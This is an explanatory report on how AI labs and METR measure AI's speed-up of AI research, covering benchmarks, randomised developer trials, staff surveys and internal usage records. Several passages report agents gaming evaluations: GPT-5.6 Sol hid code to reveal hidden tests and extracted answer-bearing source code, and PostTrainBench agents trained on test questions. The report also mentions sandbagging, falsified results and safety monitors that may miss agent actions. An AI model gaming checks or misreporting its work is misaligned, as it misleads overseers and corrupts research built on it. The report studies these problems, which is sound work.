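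Models soon began to complete harder tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed two of the three research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours.

This saturation changed the evidence Anthropic used to judge whether a model had reached its threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, and that Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily automate an entry-level researcher's job. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Two months later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the acceleration threshold, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

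OpenAI has built tests from its own engineering history. One uses pull requests, which are changes that its employees had submitted to its code. The agent gets the code as it was before the change and a description of what to do, and has to write a version that passes hidden tests. Another uses 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The agent gets the code and the records of what went wrong, and has to work out the cause.

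In August 2025, GPT-5 completed a little under half of the pull requests but solved only about 2% of the past research problems. The pull requests come with a clear goal, whereas someone diagnosing a failed training run may not know which of many components caused the failure. OpenAI had also chosen the research problems because its own staff had found them hard. The low score was therefore good evidence that GPT-5 couldn't rescue a stuck project, but it didn't show how well the model would do everyday research.

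### Newer tests of training, judgement and whole projects

PostTrainBench, which researchers in Tübingen released in early 2026, tests how well AI agents can carry out one important step in building a model. Each agent gets a small model that has learned only to predict text, and has ten hours on a single graphics chip to improve the model's score on a given benchmark. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and run the training. The best agent in the first tests averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers had released.

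That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because the developers had far more time and computing power. It also favors them in one way, because an agent could concentrate on one benchmark while the developers were making a model for general use. On a test of calling software functions, one agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already trained.

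MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents could complete such tasks even when they would take people weeks. It describes similarly strong results wherever progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making code faster.

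Agents did worse when METR tested their judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a normal part of research at METR and at AI companies. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

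These results fit those from TASTE, the test in which the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers about which of two proposals was better only 60% of the time. They also fit METR's (2026) report that Claude Mythos 5, when it attempted an open-ended research task in June, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. This standard is more subjective than an automatic test, since another employer might have accepted the same work, but it is closer to a research manager's decision about whether work is good enough to use.

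### From a score to automation

Almost all the high scores come from tasks with clear success criteria, partly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well, so the method works best when a computer can check the answer. Test designers prefer the same kind of task because it is easy to grade. METR acknowledges that any task a computer can grade could also be used for training, which makes it hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate performance in real work. When METR graded agents' work as a whole instead of using only automatic checks, the agents performed substantially worse. For example, code can pass every test and still be too disorganised for anyone else to maintain.

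*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap by comparing horizons based on METR's method with OpenAI's and Google's data on how well agents do tasks inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a capability index. The human times may also not be comparable, because METR times newcomers, while a company's employees already know the code. If an insider takes one hour on a task that takes a newcomer four, the horizons could differ fourfold even if the agent performs equally well in both settings. But the difference in human times would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 33, and OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from employees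 than on METR's original tasks.

**Contamination** can also make a score too high. A model that saw a test's questions or answers during training can remember a solution without being able to work one out. Kaggle competitors often publish their methods, and machine learning researchers often publish their code, so MLE-bench and PaperBench are likely to become less informative as new models are trained on more recent internet text. Private tasks are safer but harder for outsiders to check. METR requires companies that run open models for its tests to retain none of the data.

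Scores also depend on the software around the model, which determines the tools it can use and what happens after a failed attempt. In the first MLE-bench results, GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of competitions with one agent program and 8.7% with another. But when METR moved to new testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks changed only from 116 to 119 minutes. Extra attempts can raise scores as much as better software does, as o1-preview's results with eight attempts showed. A company with plenty of computing power could therefore get better results from a model than its published score suggests.

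Reward hacking has become a bigger problem for the longest tasks. An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons from the same runs:

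| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a hack as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the hacks out left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were the ones it most needed.

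The problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. In real research, a hack can be worse than an ordinary failure. If an agent reports that it can't speed up a training script, someone can try another approach, but if it falsifies the timing, the team may build on a false result.

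Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability.

### What low and high scores can establish

Despite these problems, a low score used to be quite strong evidence that a model could not automate AI research. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR used this result to help argue that the model posed little risk from automating AI research. The tasks were easier than real research because they were short and self-contained and had clear instructions. A model that usually failed at a day's work under those conditions could hardly replace a research team, which has to choose its own problems and work on them for months. Most of the flaws in the test, such as contamination, would have made the model look better than it was, so they strengthened the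 conclusion. The argument depended on the testers giving the model good software and enough attempts, because otherwise they might have underestimated its ability.

The argument fails once models pass the tests. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 only its 38 hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it based that view partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

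A high score doesn't establish that a model can automate AI research either. A model that completes every task in METR's collection can do well-specified technical work, but it may still choose poor questions or misjudge which results matter. It may also be too unreliable for some jobs. METR notes that certain tasks are worth handing over only if a model succeeds more than 98% of the time. No existing collection comes close to the roughly 300 highly varied tasks at each length that METR says it would take to measure a 99% horizon.

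Even a perfectly accurate horizon wouldn't show how much an agent speeds up research. If the horizon doubles, an agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to resolve. METR says that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing parts of the task themselves.

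## How much faster do people work with AI, and can they tell?

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to time them working with and without it. METR has tried this twice with software developers. In the first trial, the developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. In the second, so many developers disliked working without AI that METR considers the result unreliable. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with researchers at a frontier AI company doing their own work. Anthropic has asked its staff how much AI helps them, but the first trial gives good reason to doubt that people can tell.

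### What a trial adds to a benchmark

A benchmark score measures how well a model does a prepared task. A randomised trial can measure how much faster or slower people work when they use the model. People list the tasks they want to do, and the researchers randomly choose which ones they may use AI for. The researchers then compare how long the tasks take with and without AI.

The coin flip matters because people normally choose when to use AI. If developers used AI for the easy bugs and fixed the hard ones without it, the AI-assisted fixes would be quicker even if AI contributed nothing.

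Results also depend on what researchers measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that most earlier studies found large benefits but used either artificial exercises or loose measures of output. In one study, developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, but similar programs had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Other studies found that developers with AI produced 14–51% more lines of code or separate contributions. Those numbers can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. To avoid this problem, Becker and colleagues had developers define every task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, then measured the time to finish it.

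### METR's 2025 trial

The trial had 16 participants, all experienced developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour. On tasks where the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes reviewers requested.

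Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although everyone Becker and colleagues asked had expected AI to save time:

| Who estimated AI's effect | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting the result | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% shorter |
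| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had increased the time to 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but a 20% saving is far outside that range.

By the end, each developer had done about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without. The measured slowdown comes from times the developers reported themselves, so they seem to have known roughly how long their work took. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

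Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the projects' high standards and the developers' limited practice with AI tools. They found evidence for five and against six. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models, and the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' false impression matters more today because companies still use people's impressions as evidence. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the error, and that this part doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

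### Why the second trial was harder to run

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and many now used agents such as Claude Code. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

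The true savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the tasks that AI helps with most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

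A trial could greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on each of the first five and eight hours on each of the other five. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the measured saving will be 10%.

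More data went missing after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the longest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Agents also made it harder to track time, because a developer who started an agent and then worked on something else for an hour might not know how much of that hour to record.

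METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these developers, but thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. After talking to developers, METR came to believe that they probably gained more from AI than people had a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In a later progress report, METR wrote more confidently that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". This is plausible given the direction of the bias, but the measured times alone don't establish it.

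A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to METR's explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers may be able to tell which tasks AI will help with, even if they are poor judges of how much. This makes it more likely that the tasks they held back were ones AI would have sped up a lot.

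METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR could also give everyone the same task, as it did in its pilot uplift trial on a fixed research problem, but that would be less realistic than letting people do their own work. All these designs will get more expensive as AI improves, because they require paying people to do work that an agent could do faster.

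### What Anthropic asked its staff

Surveys are much cheaper, and a company can run them before it releases a model. Anthropic used them to help decide whether its models had reached its threshold at the time for automating an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic reports gains as percentages, which this table converts into multiples, so a 100% gain appears as 2×.

| Model | People asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity |
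|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | None said it could, but two called it a near-complete replacement | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Two said it already could, and three said it probably could within three months | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18, plus a separate poll about productivity | One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months | Average about 4× |

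Participants spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median productivity was below 3×. The median of 2× met the productivity condition, but the mean of 3.2× would not have.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such limit. It asked 16 participants whether, with better tools and supporting software, the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely. Some of the other five gave answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying that the model could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become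 more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold.

The productivity estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3× to 8×. With so few people, a single high estimate can raise the mean substantially. Without the highest answer, the mean gain would fall from 152% to about 115%.

Anthropic did no follow-up interviews after the Mythos Preview survey, though it suspected they would have reduced the number of positive answers. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 was or might soon be a replacement, and five of 18 thought so of Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Either the extra ability made little difference to this job, or staff had become stricter about what counts as a replacement. The productivity figures are also hard to compare over time. The mean fell between the first two surveys,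 but Anthropic had also stopped concentrating on its heaviest users.

### METR's criticisms of the survey

The February report relied mainly on the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic showed METR the questionnaire, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in it.

The most serious fault was that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought there was a 1% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was a 49% chance. Even if all 16 had chosen it, Anthropic could not have concluded that a replacement was very unlikely. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

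The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned the safety level the survey would help rule in or out, and the table with the most important question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could easily have worked out which answer the company expected.

METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Clearing up contradictions was sensible, but some of the other 11 might have misunderstood the question too. Checking only the higher-risk answers could reduce their number but not increase it. People may also feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than when filling in a form, although METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure.

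One of the five never answered directly, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no", and it expected the company to correct the report. METR considered the small sample a minor problem and worried more about whether employees could answer accurately at all, given the results of its 2025 trial, especially when they had to guess what a model they had barely used might do with better tools. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

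### Why people overestimate the benefit

People can correctly report how much faster they work with AI and still give a misleading picture of how much more they achieve. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week but would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website by hand. If it is worth as much as eight hours of the academic's usual work, the week was only 1.1 times as valuable as an ordinary one.

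METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to separate AI's effect on their speed from its effect on the value of their work. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4× and 2×. One question was how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR had expected a bigger gap between speed and value.

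Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported gains of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

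Kwa noted that people who enjoy programming with AI may also do more of it than their research needs. The results are easy to see, but nobody sees the work they would have done without AI.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, distinguishes three things a "productivity" gain can mean: making every employee faster, hiring more employees of the same quality, and finishing this week's particular tasks sooner. Making a hundred people work four times as fast is worth much more than hiring another three hundred, because the extra people have to coordinate and can't always divide up a problem. Anthropic's fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of 130 people, according to METR. Anthropic did not publish the question, so outsiders can't tell which meaning its staff had in mind. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as making everyone about 1.55 times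 as fast. Kwa's estimate, based on the amount of code Anthropic produced, was about 2.5×.

### What surveys can still show

The Anthropic surveys are weak evidence about the size of the uplift, but staff were fairly consistent about what the models could not do. They said both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and show good research taste. Employees can describe these failures without having to imagine working without AI, as they must when estimating uplift.

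Repeating the same question can also reveal a trend if people's errors stay roughly constant. In METR's survey, the median participant put the value of their work at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But these answers all came from a single survey, so participants were recalling the 2025 figure and predicting the 2027 one. The 2025 figure also covers the period in which METR measured a slowdown, though in a different group of people. METR hopes to ask the same participants again and compare their forecasts with what they report later.

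There is less agreement about whom to ask. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, because they may have a better view of what the work achieves. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means, even if they aren't typical. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sought people in a wider range of jobs, because the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it noted that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

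None of these choices makes up for the lack of a trial inside a frontier company. The open-source developers are a poor substitute for researchers there, who have more practice with agents, can use unreleased models and write a lot of experimental code that nobody will have to maintain. These differences would probably increase the benefit of AI, although the researchers also have to wait for training runs, which could reduce it.

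A company could run such a trial by choosing some staff at random to work without AI for a month. METR has suggested something similar to find out how much people would really pay to keep their tools. The company would lose some of those employees' output, and a month might be too short to show any effect on research results. For now, METR would like to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies, which would at least show how their staff answer the questions it has asked everyone else.

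## What do developers' internal records show?

Companies' computers record how long agents run, how much computing they use, how much code staff merge and how many experiments staff start. These records don't rely on memory, so they avoid the problem in METR's first trial, where developers misjudged how much time AI saved. But most of them count activity, which can grow much faster than progress.

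OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and in a follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June and a set of measurements in September. Google DeepMind does not seem to have released a comparable account. The closest equivalents are Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and the data on agents' success at Google's own tasks that Naam compared with METR's time horizons.

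### Agent hours and spending

| OpenAI's measure | September report (mid-August) | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. If four agents each run for six hours during a researcher's ordinary workday, the total is 24 hours, or three agent-workdays. For the September figure, OpenAI compared the total running time of agents across its research organisation with the total hours of human labour. Until June, the agents' total was smaller. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. The November figure is an average per researcher, so it may not be exactly comparable with the September figure.

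Three agent-workdays are not equivalent to three extra employees. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that running time reveals little about the quality of the work. An agent that spends two hours on the wrong fix adds as much to the total as one that spends two hours saving a training run from failure. The measure can also hide improvement, because a faster model that did the same work in half the time would log half as many agent-workdays.

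More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In September, OpenAI's counts included subagents, which other agents start, so a researcher could reach four by giving one agent a single request that it divides into parts.

OpenAI calculates the dollar figures by multiplying each researcher's usage by the price an outside customer would pay. The median rose by 62% between September and October, and the 90th percentile by 105%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's possible explanations include more activity, a move to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their supporting software behave. If a researcher switches to a model that costs three times as much per token and uses the same number of tokens, the recorded spending triples. The programmer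 Simon Willison (2026) guessed that an earlier jump, in late July, came from access to a new model.

Usage has also risen sharply in departments that do no AI research. OpenAI found that its research staff's median use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Much of the growth therefore probably reflects a company adopting a new tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* adds that OpenAI both sells the agent and measures its use.

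Spending would be better evidence of value if researchers had to give something up for it. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR got when it asked technical workers about the value of their work. The true figure could be lower, because a team that loses 40% of its people may lose less than 40% of its output, and because the question was hypothetical.

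### Code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic measures this share by counting the lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. The count misses some of Claude's lines, and other automatic tools write some of the rest, so people probably type less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

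These figures show that people at Anthropic have largely stopped typing code, but not who decided what the code should do or how long someone spent checking it. The share also can't rise much further, so it will be of little use for detecting any later acceleration.

Anthropic's code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic gives two baselines for this figure, 2021–2025 in one passage and 2024 in another. They can't both be exactly right, because output had already risen during 2025.

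Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason for padding. But people may write more code simply because it now takes less effort. Redwood Research gives this as the reason AI could write 90% of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive.

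One of Anthropic's examples shows why the extra code is hard to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they were probably not worth the time they would have taken by hand, like the academic's website in METR's example.

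Lower quality could offset some of the gain in the quantity of code. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. But human review has become a bottleneck, which is good evidence that the rest of the process has not sped up as much as writing code has.

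### Experiments and questions to colleagues

The number of experiments run is a more direct measure of research than lines of code. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any previous month since the company began counting in January 2025. The count rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is consistent with agents taking over the work of setting up and monitoring experiments.

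OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the period. With more chips, researchers could have run more experiments even if their tools had stayed the same. They might also run more because each experiment has become smaller or less carefully chosen. A researcher who used to think for a week and then run two experiments might now let an agent run twenty variants overnight. That is ten times as many experiments, but the researcher may learn only slightly more. The average also covers only "active experimenters", so it can rise if people who ran few experiments stop running any.

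A company could separate some of these explanations by counting experiments per unit of computing power, or by counting how many experiments led to a change in the next model. The second count would be particularly informative because OpenAI says most research aims to get an improvement into a core model.

OpenAI's records also show that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams hold for researchers whose experiments have gone wrong. One team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Better documentation could explain part of the decline, but the records are consistent with researchers' reports that agents are good at fixing infrastructure. Colleagues who no longer answer these questions also have more time for other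 work, a benefit that counts of code and experiments don't measure. One Anthropic employee saw a drawback, describing each question put to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### How an AI judge counts successes

These records don't show whether an agent did what someone asked. To estimate this, OpenAI uses another AI agent to classify researchers' sessions by outcome. The company groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person. For a bug fix, the evidence of success might be that the engineer merged the fix and the next training run finished.

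Often there is no evidence of whether a task succeeded. If a researcher asks an agent to explore an idea, nobody may know for weeks whether the answer was any good. OpenAI left every task with an uncertain outcome out of its September graph, along with data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose the judge examines 100 tasks and finds 42 successes, 28 failures and 30 it can't classify. The published success rate would be 60% (42 out of 70), but the true rate could be between 42% and 72%. The unclassified tasks are also likely to include much of the open-ended work that matters most for full automation.

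Success rates generally rose between January and July at each level of difficulty, but these successes included tasks on which people helped. Over about six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. Interventions ranged from answering a quick question to finding the fault that had stopped the agent, so the number of interventions doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

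In November, OpenAI reported the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so the percentages don't continue the September graph. Even when a task counted as "without intervention", a researcher still chose it and handed it over, and may have checked the result.

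The large improvement could have come from better agents or from researchers learning which tasks to give them. OpenAI found that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. If a company gave its agents only these two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from zero to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to about 47% even if the agents did not improve.

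This is plausible, because monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were giving the agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to make the agents look worse. The company cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in ability. It could isolate them by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

Anthropic's records support the same conclusion. The company uses a Claude model to grade Claude Code sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure setting, which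 Anthropic says would normally take two or three days.

The companies use different tasks, judges and definitions of success, so the 76% doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's definition also depends on users noticing mistakes, since a user who accepts bad work without reading it makes no correction. As users come to trust agents more, they may check less, which could raise measured success even if the work is no better. Both companies could test their judges by having researchers grade a random sample of the same sessions without seeing the judges' verdicts.

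### Which parts of the work AI does

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every kind of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

Planning's tiny share of the agents' output fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities. But the company measured that share in tokens, and an agent may need tens of thousands of tokens to write a program and only a few dozen to recommend cancelling a project. Planning could therefore remain a tiny fraction of the output even if researchers began taking agents' advice on most decisions.

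In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to weight tasks by their size. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic then weighted the ratings by human working time.

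By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research (a rating of 4 on the scale) in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The index's rise from 1% to 26% in six months could exaggerate how suddenly AI's role grew, because a task counts as led by AI only once AI does most of it. If Claude's share of many tasks rose from slightly under half to slightly over half, the index could jump even though people's work had changed only a little. Publishing the full distribution of ratings for both months would show whether this happened. The result also depends on Claude's judgement of its own role, which is a weakness in a figure that people may use to decide how dangerous Claude is.

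OpenAI published one figure about the balance between safety and other research. Contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any area it tracked. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The increase is encouraging for anyone worried that safety research will fall behind, but the figure is a proxy for where people directed their effort and doesn't measure whether the research kept up.

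Anthropic's records also indicate how little agent activity people see. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them before the agents could act. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these went to a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the first monitor misses some of what they try.

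### A test of research judgement

Anthropic also used its records to test whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, drawn from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It gave several models the work up to that point and asked them to propose what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

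Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers made poor choices, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is a better researcher than they are. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a poor choice at one decision in ten, these rates imply that the model would make the better suggestion about a quarter of the time overall.

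The second set of moments is also a useful check on the judge, because a judge biased towards Claude's suggestions would have favoured them there too. The improvement from 51% to 64% is therefore decent evidence that newer models are better at getting a stuck investigation moving. It is weaker evidence about research taste in general, because the choice of a next step in debugging is much easier to assess than the choice of a research programme, and the model didn't have to recognise for itself that the work had gone wrong.

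When OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop". Asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited the ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. A few recollections can't establish a trend, but recording where the successful ideas came from for every model would be more informative about automated AI research than another count of tokens.

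### What the companies leave out

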